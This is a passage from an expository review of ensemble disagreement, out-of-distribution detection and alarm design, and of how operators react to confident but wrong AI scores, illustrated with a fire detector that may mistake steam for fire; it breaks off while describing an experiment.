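An average score of 50% can mean that every member is unsure or that confident members contradict each other. Researchers separate the two with entropy, a measure of how evenly a model spreads its probability. For a yes-or-no question with score p, it is

H(p) = −p × ln(p) − (1 − p) × ln(1 − p)

Entropy is 0 at complete certainty and reaches its maximum of 0.693 at p = 0.5. *Fast and reliable uncertainty quantification with neural network ensembles* (2024) describes the usual calculation for image classifiers. The entropy of the average score gives the total uncertainty. The average of the members' own entropies gives the ambiguity that each member finds in the input. Subtracting one from the other leaves the disagreement:

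disagreement = H(average score) − average of the members' H

The table applies this to two models.

| Scores for fire | Average score | Total entropy | Average own entropy | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 and 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.056 | 0.637 |
| 0.70 and 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.611 | 0.082 |
| 0.50 and 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| 0.99 and 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.056 | 0.056 | 0 |

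The first three pairs have the same average, but only the first has a large disagreement. In the last row, the disagreement is 0 however wrong the two models are. A single network also has a disagreement of 0, because it has nothing to be compared with.

Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, warn that the split between ambiguity and lack of knowledge is a modelling convention, not a property of the data. The same variation can count as either, depending on the choice of model and features.

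The formula also treats only one kind of ignorance as disagreement. Wimmer, Bischl and Bothmann (2025) illustrate this in *Trust Me, I Know the Way* with a coin that may be biased. Someone might think every degree of bias is equally likely, or might be sure that the coin always lands on the same side but not know which side. The formula gives its highest value in the second case, when the members are certain and contradict each other.

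Wimmer and colleagues tested when networks disagree about unfamiliar inputs. They trained ensembles of three networks to sort the digits 1 to 9 into three groups, then showed them zeros. In some versions, the colour of the whole image gave away the group in nearly all the training examples. Networks trained on these versions gave confident, conflicting answers to the zeros. Without the colours, disagreement varied widely from image to image and was seldom complete, although the zeros were just as new. An operator who used disagreement to measure novelty would therefore have reached different conclusions about how unfamiliar the zeros were, depending on whether the training images had colours.

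In another version, a single coloured pixel revealed the group in every training image. The networks disagreed about the zeros at first, but began to agree again later in training. Wimmer and colleagues note that models can all learn the same shortcut, in which case their disagreement gives no warning.

### Why separate models make the same mistake

Suppose each of five detectors has a 20% chance of mistaking steam for fire. All five make the mistake together only 0.03% of the time if their errors are independent, but 20% of the time if they all fail for the same reason.

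Random starting weights do not guarantee that the copies are independent. The five humidity weights above were far apart, but designers normally start weights close to zero. If the five had started between −0.5 and 0.5, every copy would score sunlit steam between 0.995 and 0.999. Many designers also penalise large weights during training, which would pull all five towards 0 and make the copies even more alike.

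Deep networks can also agree because a different random start does not change which features help to separate the training classes. Every member may therefore discard the difference between steam and smoke. More training data tends to reduce disagreement, because it narrows the range of models that fit the data.

Recent measurements suggest that even models from different companies share many errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 language models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Picking among the wrong answers at random would have produced a match 33% of the time. On a second set of questions, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Pairs with the same architecture matched more often. So did pairs of more accurate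 models, even when their developers and architectures differed.

Voting helps less when models make the same errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. The weaker models probably account for part of this gap, since all votes counted equally.

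The results better support using disagreement as a warning. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions. The majority was wrong on 15.7%, so in about nine out of ten of those cases at least one model had the right answer. But it is a weak signal when only one of the 15 disagrees, because weaker models also disagree with right answers.

Errors in forecasts overlap in a similar way. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.77. If the three models' errors are equally large, averaging their forecasts reduces the variance of the error by only 15%, compared with 67% for independent errors. Some of this correlation comes from the events themselves. For example, two forecasters who both say 50% will be wrong by the same amount whatever happens, even if they reasoned differently.

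These studies tested language models, not detectors that process images or sensor data. Members of a deep ensemble share their training data and usually their architecture, so they may well have even more errors in common than models from different companies do.

### Disagreement compared with a confidence threshold

Changing the input instead of the model can also produce more varied answers. Thimma Krishnaram, Hu and Saravanan (2026), in *When Surface Form Changes Moderation Decisions*, tested this on a system that screens posts for hate speech. It allows posts with a hate score below 0.031, flags those above 0.80, and sends the rest to a human reviewer. They trained the model and set the thresholds on English posts, then produced two versions of each of 3,017 test posts, one in a mixture of Tamil and English and one in Tamil alone.

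They compared two rules for choosing which further posts to send for review. Under the confidence rule, a reviewer sees every post for which the model's top score is below 0.965. Under the disagreement rule, the system processes both the English post and its other version, and a reviewer sees the post if the two lead to different actions.

| Version and rule | Hateful posts allowed | Other posts wrongly flagged | Posts sent to review |
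|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed, original thresholds | 1.1% | 10.4% | 29.7% |
| Mixed, confidence rule | 1.6% | 3.2% | 41.7% |
| Mixed, disagreement rule | 0.3% | 4.6% | 35.5% |
| Tamil, original thresholds | 0.9% | 6.0% | 63.7% |
| Tamil, confidence rule | 1.2% | 0.7% | 78.6% |
| Tamil, disagreement rule | 0.5% | 1.4% | 67.5% |

For both versions, the disagreement rule let fewer hateful posts through than the confidence rule and sent fewer posts to reviewers, but it wrongly flagged more posts that weren't hateful. Its remaining errors occurred when the two versions led to the same wrong action.

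The comparison gives disagreement an advantage, because only that rule had access to the original English, the language the model was trained on. In use, the system would have to produce the English version itself, and Thimma Krishnaram and colleagues did not measure the resources that step would need or the errors it would introduce. Many detectors have no equivalent of the English version. A camera can photograph the steam again from another angle, but the steam may still look like smoke.

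### Pilots with conflicting weather displays

Operators already work with sources that contradict each other. In *Reactions of Air Transport Flight Crews to Displays of Weather*, a study for NASA, Bliss, Fallon and colleagues (2005) put 15 two-pilot airline crews in a desktop flight simulator. They excluded three crews from the analysis because the weather displays had appeared at the wrong points in the flight. Each crew flew from New York to Miami and back, meeting three weather events on each leg. At 160, 80, 40 and 20 nautical miles from each event, the crew saw one image from the aircraft's own radar and another relayed from NEXRAD, a network of ground-based weather radars, and then decided whether to change course. For some events both images showed bad weather, and for others only one did.

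When the two displays disagreed, the crews' confidence that the weather was real depended on which display showed it. Their confidence averaged 92 out of 100 when both displays showed the weather, but 68 when only the relayed image did. In that case they were also much less likely to want to change course.

Two airline captains determined the best decision for each point in advance, and the crews' decisions matched theirs in 171 of 288 cases (59%). After adjusting for factors such as distance and trust, Bliss and colleagues found that, compared with when both displays showed weather, the odds of a correct decision were about four times as high when only the relayed image showed it and about half as high when only the onboard radar did. Yet crews were least confident in their decisions when only the relayed image showed weather (87 out of 100) and most confident when the displays agreed (93).

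The crews tended to stay on course anyway, so their high accuracy with only the relayed image may mean that the captains often advised staying on course in those cases. Bliss and colleagues also conclude that trust in the onboard radar led to some wrong decisions in the same situation. The accuracy figures are rough because there were only 12 crews and their early decisions influenced later ones about the same weather.

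A later survey of 108 pilots, *An Examination of Pilot-Reported Trust and Response to Information Conflicts*, found a similar preference for the established source. The most common conflicts were about weather, typically between a certified system in the instrument panel and an uncertified app. Most pilots trusted the certified system and acted on it. They said they knew the source and found it accurate, that their training and the rules required them to use it, and that it showed the more dangerous situation.

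Pilots can settle a conflict this way because they know how their instruments differ. The members of a deep ensemble differ only in their random starting weights and the order of their training examples, so an officer has no reason to prefer one network over another. Experience with conflicting instruments may therefore help little when the networks disagree.

### Panels of AI advisers

Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, tested panels of equally reliable advisers. Each adviser was a decision tree, a simple model that sorts cases by a series of tests, and was right on exactly 35 of 50 cases. In the main experiment, 260 people predicted someone's income, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether a speed-dater would want a second meeting. They answered alone, saw the advice of one, three or five trees in turn, and answered again.

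Three advisers were better than one on two of the three tasks. On the income task, average accuracy was 73.7% with three advisers and 70.6% with one. Five advisers were not significantly better than one on any task.

The effect of a panel depended on whether it was unanimous. The table shows how often participants with three advisers kept a correct first answer when the majority was wrong, and how often they gave up a wrong first answer when the majority was correct.

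| Task | Kept a right answer: unanimous panel | Kept a right answer: one dissenter | Corrected a wrong answer: unanimous panel | Corrected a wrong answer: one dissenter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 21% | 60% | 90% | 46% |
| Reoffending | 42% | 75% | 54% | 31% |
| Dating | 32% | 65% | 59% | 37% |

One dissenter made people much better at resisting a wrong majority, but also less willing to follow a right one. *Does More Advice Help?* (2024) found the same trade-off with second opinions from other people, which reduced overreliance on an AI model but increased underreliance.

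With five advisers, participants' answers improved when the advisers split four to one but not when they split three to two. Tsuchiya and Baba attribute the lack of improvement to confusion. A three-to-two split also contains less information than a clear majority, so participants may have had little to gain from it.

The figures for unanimous panels matter most when a novel input misleads every model. In the income task, people abandoned a right answer about four times out of five when all three advisers contradicted it. Five copies of a model that all report 99% confidence in a wrong label for sunlit steam could therefore mislead an officer more than one copy would.

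### Showing every member or a summary

A designer can show each model's answer or combine them into one figure. Some hurricane maps draw a line for each predicted track, while others show a single shaded cone. A fire detector might show the average of its models' scores. Four models at 0.99 and one at 0.01 average 0.79, as do five models that all score 0.79, so an officer who sees only "79%" cannot tell the two cases apart. The disagreement in the first case is 0.45, which suggests that the training data did not determine the answer. In the second it is 0, and the scene is merely ambiguous.

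Showing every member's answer has its own drawback, since the officer has to read and combine the answers. Tsuchiya and Baba cite earlier research in which a simple average or majority vote of several pieces of advice usually beat people's own choices among them.

In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people whether the prices of used cars were reasonable. Everyone saw a language model's overall verdict, and half also saw its separate verdicts from the photographs alone and from the written specifications alone. The researchers chose the cars so that the overall verdict was right 75% of the time, whether or not the two separate verdicts agreed.

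Participants who saw the separate verdicts followed correct advice more often (74.7% against 69.8%) but rejected incorrect advice less often (35.8% against 41.9%). Their overall accuracy was 2.2 percentage points higher, a difference that was not statistically significant. The extra trust came from cases where the verdicts agreed, and seeing them disagree did not change what people decided.

In most systems, agreement among models is some evidence that an answer is right, so people would be partly justified in following the answer more often when the models agree. The experiment deliberately removed the link between agreement and correctness. A novel input can also remove that link if it affects every model in the same way.

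Mishra and colleagues suggest showing the models' separate answers only when they conflict, and explaining what the conflict means for the system's reliability. A fire display could normally show the average score and add a message when the models disagree, such as "4 of 5 models report fire. The scene may be unlike the training data." This avoids presenting agreement as proof. But, as with a novelty flag, officers may be reassured when no message appears, and five models that all don't use humidity would produce no message for steam.

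## Can the system tell that an input is new, and what do false warnings cost?

Novelty flags, abstention and ensemble disagreement can warn an officer about sunlit steam only if some number inside the system changes when steam appears. Li and colleagues argue that designers have no good reason to expect such a change in a classifier trained only on familiar classes. For example, a network can learn to tell cats from dogs without learning what distinguishes an airplane from both, however obvious the difference is to a person.

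On this view, a measure of novelty should test whether an input comes from a different source than the training data, but the usual measures don't. A confidence score only compares the network's own labels with one another, and a distance measure uses only the features the network has learned. Both have some success because low confidence or a large distance often coincides with a different source, but it doesn't always.

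### Tests on unseen classes

Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 network on photographs of airplanes, cats and trucks, which it classified with 95% accuracy, and then tested it on dogs. The network's features for dogs overlapped almost entirely with those for cats, and the Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing. In a similar test, a small network was trained on cars and trucks. It labelled dogs as trucks about as confidently as it labelled real trucks.

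The opposite error occurs on familiar inputs. Many ImageNet photographs show several objects, and a network may be unsure which to name. Its confidence then falls even though the photograph comes from the same source as the training data. When the researchers compared such photographs with ones of unseen classes, measures based on uncertainty separated the two groups with an AUROC of only about 0.6. A fire detector with this weakness would give warnings about cluttered but ordinary scenes.

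Researchers measured how often novel images went undetected in 14 networks, with ImageNet as the familiar data. They set each threshold to flag 5% of familiar images. The confidence score missed 66.5% of novel images, averaged over the networks and three collections: unseen object classes, textures, and wild species. Three other scores based on the logits missed more than 60%. The largest network, a version of DINOv2 pretrained on internet-scale data, still missed between 45% and 56% of each collection with the confidence score.

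Language models can do even worse. One model tested judged whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither, and was right on 96% of familiar pairs. At the same 5% threshold, its confidence score failed to flag as unfamiliar 96% of the sentence pairs from a collection of image captions and 83% of those from a question-answering collection.

### Missing features and unused ones

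A detector can fail because the network discarded the relevant difference, or because the detector fails to pick out the relevant features among those that remain. Li and colleagues distinguished between these causes by training a simple classifier on the features of both familiar and novel images. Designers of a real detector don't have the novel images in advance. Even with this advantage, the classifier could not fully separate the two groups in the harder collections, so some of the information was missing from the features.

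Much of the remaining error came from irrelevant features. Computing the Mahalanobis distance from only the most useful combinations of features raised its AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. But choosing those combinations required novel images, and in one network the combinations that best detected unseen objects worsened the detection of textures and wild species. Designers who do not know what novel inputs to expect therefore cannot know which features to use.

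In *Decodable but Not Detectable*, Balachandran (2026) found a similar gap in 19 tests on images, documents and text. A classifier that had seen labelled novel examples detected the novelty with an AUROC between 0.87 and 1.00, but no detector without such examples did as well. A flawed benchmark can also cause a bad result. One detector had an AUROC of 0.326, far worse than guessing, because the supposedly novel class was in the training data. After Balachandran removed that class and retrained the model, the AUROC rose to 0.911.

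### Ensembles, outliers and models of the data

Li and colleagues also object to ensembles because more training data reduces disagreement among the members. With unlimited familiar data, the members would agree on every input, even novel ones, so disagreement can't be a measure of novelty. In an experiment with a classifier for airplanes, dogs and trucks, a measure of uncertainty about the model became worse at detecting novel images as the training set grew. The experiment approximated only the uncertainty in the last layer, so it may exaggerate how quickly separately trained deep networks come to agree.

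Training on examples of novel images improves detection but can reduce accuracy on familiar classes. The researchers trained a CIFAR-10 network to give low confidence on a collection of unrelated photographs. It became better at detecting most kinds of unseen class, though not handwritten digits. Its accuracy fell by more than 10% on altered images of its own ten classes, such as blurred or noisy ones. A detector trained this way might give more useful warnings about unfamiliar objects but misclassify ordinary objects more often in bad weather.

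Another approach is to train a generative model, which learns what familiar inputs look like, and to flag inputs to which it assigns a low probability. Li and colleagues object that an input can be improbable without being novel. Suppose the training data contain 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat, and dogs and cats are equally common. Each dog breed is then 100 times rarer than each cat breed, so a model that has learned the breeds will assign any dog a probability 100 times lower than any cat. In their tests, a generative model trained on ImageNet failed badly at detecting textures but did reasonably well on wild species.

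Later evidence from medicine is more favourable to generative models. Bomatter and Gouk (2026), in *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments*, tested both approaches on electroencephalograms (EEGs), which record the brain's electrical activity. They altered the recordings to imitate plausible faults, such as electrodes connected in the wrong order or a mismatched sampling rate. Scores from a classifier largely failed to detect the changes, as Li and colleagues would expect. The generative model's scores did considerably better, and improved as the changes became more severe. These were signal faults, so the result does not show that a generative model would recognise an unfamiliar disease.

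Bomatter and Gouk also found that both kinds of score helped predict when the classifier would be wrong. This makes the argument by Li and colleagues less important in practice, because an operator mainly needs to know whether to doubt the answer. When an input is familiar but difficult, the warning "unlike training data" is false, but "this answer may be wrong" may still be useful.

### What pretraining improves

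Li and colleagues accept that pretraining on many classes helps. Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil measured the benefit with DINOv3, a successor to DINOv2, in *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (2026). They left the network unchanged and computed each image's Mahalanobis distance from the average familiar image, without using class labels. The table gives the AUROC for three network sizes.

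| Familiar images | Novel images | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.864 | 0.923 | 0.970 |
| 200 ImageNet classes | SSB-hard | 0.714 | 0.795 | 0.865 |
| 200 ImageNet classes | NINCO | 0.700 | 0.800 | 0.908 |

SSB-hard and NINCO contain classes that resemble the familiar ones. A more elaborate detector gave almost the same results with the large network, so improving the network mattered more than improving the detector.

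*One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) compared 56 models and found that better accuracy on familiar images did not reliably improve the detection of novel ones, and sometimes made it worse. The particular pairing of model and detector accounted for more than 20% of the variation in performance, so a detector that did well in a published test may do badly with a different model.

The newest benchmark results vary widely with the kind of novelty. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) tested 21 detectors with EVA02-L, a strong classifier. At a threshold that flagged 5% of familiar images, the best detector missed only 17% of the images in NINCO and 19% of those in ImageNet-OOD, the collection of unseen object classes that Li and colleagues used.

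The ImageNet-OOD figure probably makes the classifier look better than it would on an operator's novel inputs, which are unlikely to have been in its pretraining data. The ImageNet-OOD images come from ImageNet-21k, a larger version of ImageNet, and EVA02-L had trained on ImageNet-21k before its final training on the 1,000 familiar classes. Li and colleagues had already noticed a jump in performance among networks pretrained this way.

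Rozumnyi and colleagues then built a harder test from labelling mistakes in ImageNet. They found 655 photographs that carried the label of a familiar class but showed something outside all 1,000 classes. One showed a Denison barb, a small fish, but was labelled "electric ray". EVA02-L missed 65% of these photographs even with its best detector, and seven other classifiers missed between 64% and 80%. The test is deliberately difficult, because people had already mistaken every image for a familiar class. It measures how well detectors recognise lookalikes as new, and lookalikes are the novel inputs most likely to mislead an operator.

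### Novelty that designers can anticipate

If designers know roughly what novel inputs to expect, they can add an "other" class and train it on examples. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, using cups and skyscrapers as examples of "other". The network correctly put bottles and cans in the "other" class because they resemble cups, but it failed on hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines.

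Rozumnyi and colleagues obtained a similar result with words instead of training images, using vision-language models, which measure how well a picture matches a written name. The system compared each photograph with the names of the 1,000 familiar classes and a list of possible novel ones, and flagged it if the novel names accounted for too much of the match. The best system missed 51% of the novel photographs when a language model wrote the list of lookalikes, but only 6% when the list included the correct names of the novel objects. The model's features therefore captured the difference between the barb and the ray, but the system needed the right name to use it.

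The fire detector's designers could collect examples of foreseeable causes such as steam, dust, fog and welding sparks, or at least list those causes. For causes that nobody foresaw, the system still depends on a general measure of novelty.

For some changes, a warning is the wrong goal. Li and colleagues point out that a hospital would usually prefer a model that reads scans from a new machine correctly to one that only reports that the machine is new. Designers make networks insensitive to harmless changes, for example by training them on shifted or noisy copies of each image. The better this works, the less the network's output responds to such changes, and the less useful that output is for detecting them.

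### From error rates to an operator's day

When novel inputs are rare, most novelty flags are false, like the airport scanner's alarms. Suppose a system receives 100,000 inputs a day, flags 40% of the novel ones and wrongly flags 5% of the familiar ones. These rates are slightly better than the average that Li and colleagues measured for the confidence score. The table shows the result for two frequencies of novel inputs.

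| | 1 in 1,000 is novel | 1 in 20 is novel |
|---|---|---|
| Novel inputs | 100 | 5,000 |
| Novel inputs flagged | 40 | 2,000 |
| Novel inputs missed | 60 | 3,000 |
| Familiar inputs wrongly flagged | 4,995 | 4,750 |
| Share of flags that are true | 0.8% | 30% |

By Bayes' rule, a flag multiplies the odds of novelty by 8 (40% / 5%), from 1:999 to 8:999 or from 1:19 to 8:19.

If 1 input in 1,000 were novel, the system would raise a flag about every 17 seconds, day and night. At 30 seconds per check, one day's flags would take 42 hours to review. Operators would also learn little from the absence of a flag, since about 1 in 1,600 unflagged inputs would be novel, compared with 1 in 1,000 of all inputs.

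Catching more novel inputs would hardly change this. If the system flagged all 100, 2% of its flags would be correct, because the 4,995 false ones would remain. For half the flags to be correct while the system still caught 40 novel inputs, it could wrongly flag only 40 of the 99,900 familiar ones, or 0.04% instead of 5%. Raising the threshold can bring the rate closer to 0.04%, but the system will then miss more novel inputs.

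They can also show the flag only when the detector raises an alarm. Suppose it raises 200 alarms a day and 10 of them come from novel inputs such as steam. If the system still flags 40% of novel inputs and 5% of familiar ones, the officer sees about 14 flags a day, 4 of them correct. That is manageable, and each flag appears when the officer already has a decision to make. But the system gives no warning when an unfamiliar kind of fire fails to set off the alarm.

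### False alarms and a second task

The harm from false warnings depends on how people react to them. Researchers distinguish compliance, which means acting when the alarm sounds, from reliance, which means attending to other work while it is silent. False alarms tend to reduce compliance, which is known as the cry-wolf effect, while missed dangers tend to reduce reliance.

Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, tested both effects with student pilots. Each pilot used a joystick to keep a cursor on target, as a stand-in for flying, while watching a small traffic display for aircraft that would come within three nautical miles. A new aircraft appeared every ten seconds, and about half were on a conflicting course. An alert, spoken or shown as a coloured border, warned of conflicts. In the first experiment, with 12 pilots, it gave 10 false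 alarms and missed 10 conflicts for every 80 aircraft. In the second, with 12 other pilots, it gave 16 false alarms and missed 4 conflicts.

The pilots did better when the warning system gave more false alarms but missed fewer conflicts. Their ability to tell conflicts from safe passes, measured on a scale where 0 is guessing, rose from 1.89 to 3.38. For someone who favours neither answer, that is equivalent to going from 83% to 95% correct. Their joystick error was also about 11% lower, probably because they could trust that no alarm meant no conflict and so looked at the traffic display less often. They showed only a small cry-wolf effect, taking about a second longer to respond in some conditions.

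This is evidence for setting an alert's threshold low, but it comes from comparing two small groups. The alert in the second experiment was slightly more accurate overall, and Wickens and Colcombe could not fully explain why the pilots improved so much. They suggest that slower responses gave each conflict more time to develop, which made it easier to judge.

They also warn against applying the result to systems with far more false alarms. In the second experiment, 70% of the alerts were true. In a system that watches for rare dangers, well under half may be true, and the cry-wolf effect may then be much stronger. A novelty flag that is right 0.8% of the time is far outside the range they tested.

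### When most alarms are false

In *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014) varied the share of true alarms from 10% to 90% in four experiments with 256 participants. When half or fewer of the alarms were true and participants could not check them, most participants left a significant number unanswered.

People often respond to about the same share of alarms as they believe to be true, which is called probability matching. Manzey and colleagues cite a 1995 experiment by Bliss, Gilson and Deaton in which most participants did this when 25%, 50% or 75% of alarms were true. This is not the best strategy if missing a true alarm and answering a false one are equally bad. When 80% of alarms are true, someone who answers all of them is right 80% of the time, while someone who answers a random 80% is right only 68% of the time (0.8 ×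 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2).

Matching would make the novelty flag in the example almost useless. An officer who answered 0.8% of the 5,035 flags a day would answer about 40. If the officer couldn't tell which flags were true, they would answer only about one true flag every three days, although the system produces 40 true flags a day. This is an extrapolation, because none of these experiments went as low as 0.8%.

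The cry-wolf effect was much weaker when participants could check each alarm against other data, even though checking took time from another task. This was still true when Manzey and colleagues made checking more laborious, but adding a further task did change how people responded. They give remote smoke detectors as an example of alarms that people can't verify. An officer with a live camera view is better able to check a warning than one with only a light on a panel, provided there are few enough warnings to look into.

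### Alarms with more than one level

A likelihood alarm has several levels, so that people can focus on the warnings most likely to be true. Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk (2014), in *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems*, tested the idea with 44 students in a simulated chemical plant. The students calculated orders for chemicals while a monitoring system checked 100 containers, about 30 of which were faulty. They could not inspect the containers themselves and had five seconds to decide whether to repair each one.

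Each version of the system gave 68 alerts, 43% of them true. The ordinary alarm showed every alert in red. The three-stage system, which counts "no alert" as a stage, divided them into red alarms (88% true) and yellow warnings (29% true). The four-stage system used red (88%), amber (50%) and yellow (18%). The last two columns of the table are estimates that assume students could not tell true alerts from false ones of the same colour.

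| System | Alerts answered | Faulty containers ignored | Needless repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary alarm | 38 of 68 | about 13 | about 22 |
| Three stages | 16 of 16 red, 12 of 52 yellow | about 12 | about 10 |
| Four stages | 16 of 16 red, 12 of 18 amber, 1 of 34 yellow | about 9 | about 9 |

Students made significantly fewer wrong decisions with three stages than with the ordinary alarm, and fewer still with four, mainly because they made fewer needless repairs. The number of faulty containers they ignored, which is the more dangerous error, did not differ significantly between the systems. Performance on the ordering task did not improve either, although it had in an earlier study by Wiczorek and Manzey.

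Wiczorek and colleagues suspect that students simplified the four-stage system, treating red and amber as alarms and yellow as no alarm. In that case an ordinary alarm with a higher threshold might have worked just as well.

Wickens and Colcombe found no general benefit from a third alert level for pilots. The amber alert marked aircraft that would pass three or four miles away, the hardest cases to judge. In the first experiment, joystick error was about 7% higher with the graded alert than with the simple one. One possible reason for the different results is that most of the pilots' alerts were true, so there were fewer false ones to sort out. The pilots also had to judge the amber cases from the traffic display, which took attention away from flying, while the students could only guess.

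Many novelty flags are false, like many of the chemical plant's alarms, so sorting them into levels might help. But people answered every red alarm in the plant because 88% were true. If 1 input in 1,000 is novel, a red flag can be that reliable only if it is about 7,000 times as likely to appear on a novel input as on a familiar one. A dead sensor or a covered lens might meet this standard because it can produce readings more extreme than almost anything in the training data. Steam that shares the features of a fire would get a yellow flag at best, and students using the three-stage system ignored 40 of their 52 yellow warnings.

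## What operators do when the score is high and wrong

If no novelty flag appears for the steam, or if the officer ignores one, the only safeguard left is the officer's judgement. The case for showing operators the probability assumes they will discount it when it is misleading. Researchers have tested this assumption by giving people wrong advice, in some experiments with a high score attached, and measuring how often they follow it.

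### Pilots with wrong information about ice

In 2001, Sarter and Schroeder tested two kinds of display on 27 pilots, who each flew 20 simulated approaches in icing conditions. Nine pilots had no aid, nine had a status display, which shows the aircraft's condition, and nine had a command display, which shows what action to take. The researchers varied whether the aid was accurate and whether the pilots were familiar with the icing condition.

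Accurate information from either a status display or a command display helped the pilots handle the ice. With inaccurate information, they did worse than the pilots who had no aid. The harm was greatest with command displays and in unfamiliar icing. Sarter and Schroeder concluded that a status display may be the better choice in high-risk work unless the aid is perfectly reliable.

A status display may do less harm because the pilot still has to choose a response, and may notice while choosing that something doesn't fit. Similarly, a fire display that reads "bright, flickering haze near the window" gives the officer a chance to think of steam that "evacuate" would not.

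The result for unfamiliar icing is more worrying, because conditions that are new to a detector may well be new to the operator too. However, the groups were small. The experiment also compared kinds of information, not levels of confidence, so it shows that wrong information can be worse than none, but not how much a high score adds to the harm.

### Clinicians with wrong suggestions

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms. The radiologists saw suggested ratings they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to make the system credible, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists,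 the figures were 82% and 46%.

The ten correct suggestions resemble an operator's normal experience. When a detector has worked well on familiar inputs for months, the operator already trusts it by the time a novel input arrives.

The dermatologists in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* were much harder to mislead than members of the public who classified paintings in an earlier study, but they also gained less from correct advice. When their own decision was right and the AI's advice was wrong, they kept their decision 85.6% of the time. When they were wrong and the AI was right, they switched only 10% of the time. They avoided most of the harm from wrong advice by making little use of the AI's advice in general.

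The dermatologists had decided before they saw the advice. An officer whose first information is "fire, 99%" has no earlier decision to defend, so may be easier to mislead.

### Lay participants and high scores

Researchers can isolate the effect of a high score only by varying the confidence shown with wrong advice. Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) did this in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, with 184 members of the public and 20 logic puzzles. Participants chose one of five answers, saw advice labelled with high, medium or low confidence, and then answered again. The advice was right for half the puzzles.

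For eight puzzles, right advice was labelled high confidence and wrong advice low confidence, and the advice raised participants' accuracy by 20 percentage points. For seven other puzzles the labels were reversed, and accuracy rose by only 2 points. Participants were also more likely to abandon a right answer for wrong advice if the advice was labelled high confidence. The researchers' index of this bias was 0.46 for high confidence and 0.14 for low.

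The appropriate and misleading labels appeared on different puzzles, so differences in difficulty may explain part of the gap. The puzzles were also very hard. People in a pilot study solved about 26% of them without help, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. Most participants therefore had little evidence of their own to weigh against a confident answer.

A score that is only slightly too high can also do harm. Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, ran two experiments with 126 people each. Participants guessed which of three American cities a photograph showed, then saw an AI's answer and could change their own. The AI was right 70% of the time. Its average confidence was 70% for one group and 80% for another.

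In the first experiment, participants practised on ten photographs without finding out which answers were right. In the second, the researchers told participants beforehand whether the AI was overconfident, and revealed the right answer after each practice photograph. In both experiments, participants then judged 30 more photographs without feedback. In the table, the misuse rate is how often participants adopted wrong advice, and the disuse rate is how often they rejected right advice.

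| | Average confidence 70%, no feedback | Average confidence 80%, no feedback | Average confidence 80%, warning and feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse rate | 28% | 41% | 32% |
| Disuse rate | 73% | 73% | 80% |
| Gain in accuracy from advice | 11.9 points | 7.2 points | 8.0 points |

Without feedback, only 26% of people using the overconfident AI noticed that it was overconfident. With the warning and feedback, 74% did. The higher figure is less impressive because the researchers had told this group that the AI was overconfident, and a quarter still gave a different answer.

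The warning reduced misuse but increased disuse, so participants gained little overall. Once they knew that the confidence scores were too high, they trusted the AI's answers less, even though the answers were as accurate as in the other groups. An officer who hears that "the scores can be too high" might similarly start to doubt correct fire alarms.

### When the display always shows high confidence

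People find it easier to discount a misleading score when they can see the right answer for themselves. In one online experiment, 130 lay participants supervised a model that sorted photographs of cats and dogs. In each of ten rounds, they had 15 seconds to correct the model's mistakes in a set of 15 photographs, of which it had mislabeled about three. A photograph had a green border if the model's confidence was at least 80% and a yellow border if it was lower. Some participants worked with a calibrated model and the others with a model that was highly confident whether it was right or wrong.

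*Trustworthiness Perceptions of Machine Learning Algorithms* (2024) reports that participants did better with the calibrated model. Over the ten rounds, they also came to rate its performance more highly and became more willing to rely on it.

*Exploring User Evaluations of Machine Learning Models* (Meyers, Murry and colleagues, 2025) analysed what the same participants wrote afterwards. Those with the calibrated model more often said they trusted it and used the colours to decide where to look, while those with the always-confident model more often expressed distrust and said they checked every photograph themselves. The researchers did not test the differences in how often these comments appeared for significance.

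These participants apparently stopped relying on an uninformative score, as the argument for showing probabilities requires. But they had only one second per photograph, and they still did worse than the other group. Errors were also unusually easy to detect, since almost anyone can tell a cat from a dog, while steam and smoke are harder to distinguish on a camera feed.

Engineers developed this type of calibrated model to give low confidence to unfamiliar objects, but the experiment included only cats and dogs. *Investigating the Effects of Classification Model Error Type on Trust-relevant Criteria* (Harris, Capiola and colleagues, 2025) reports a companion experiment, with 130 different participants, that added squirrels and other small mammals. Participants knew that the model could recognise only cats and dogs. It made five errors in every round of 15 photographs, and all five had yellow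 borders. In one group the errors were mislabelled cats and dogs, and in the other they were all novel animals.

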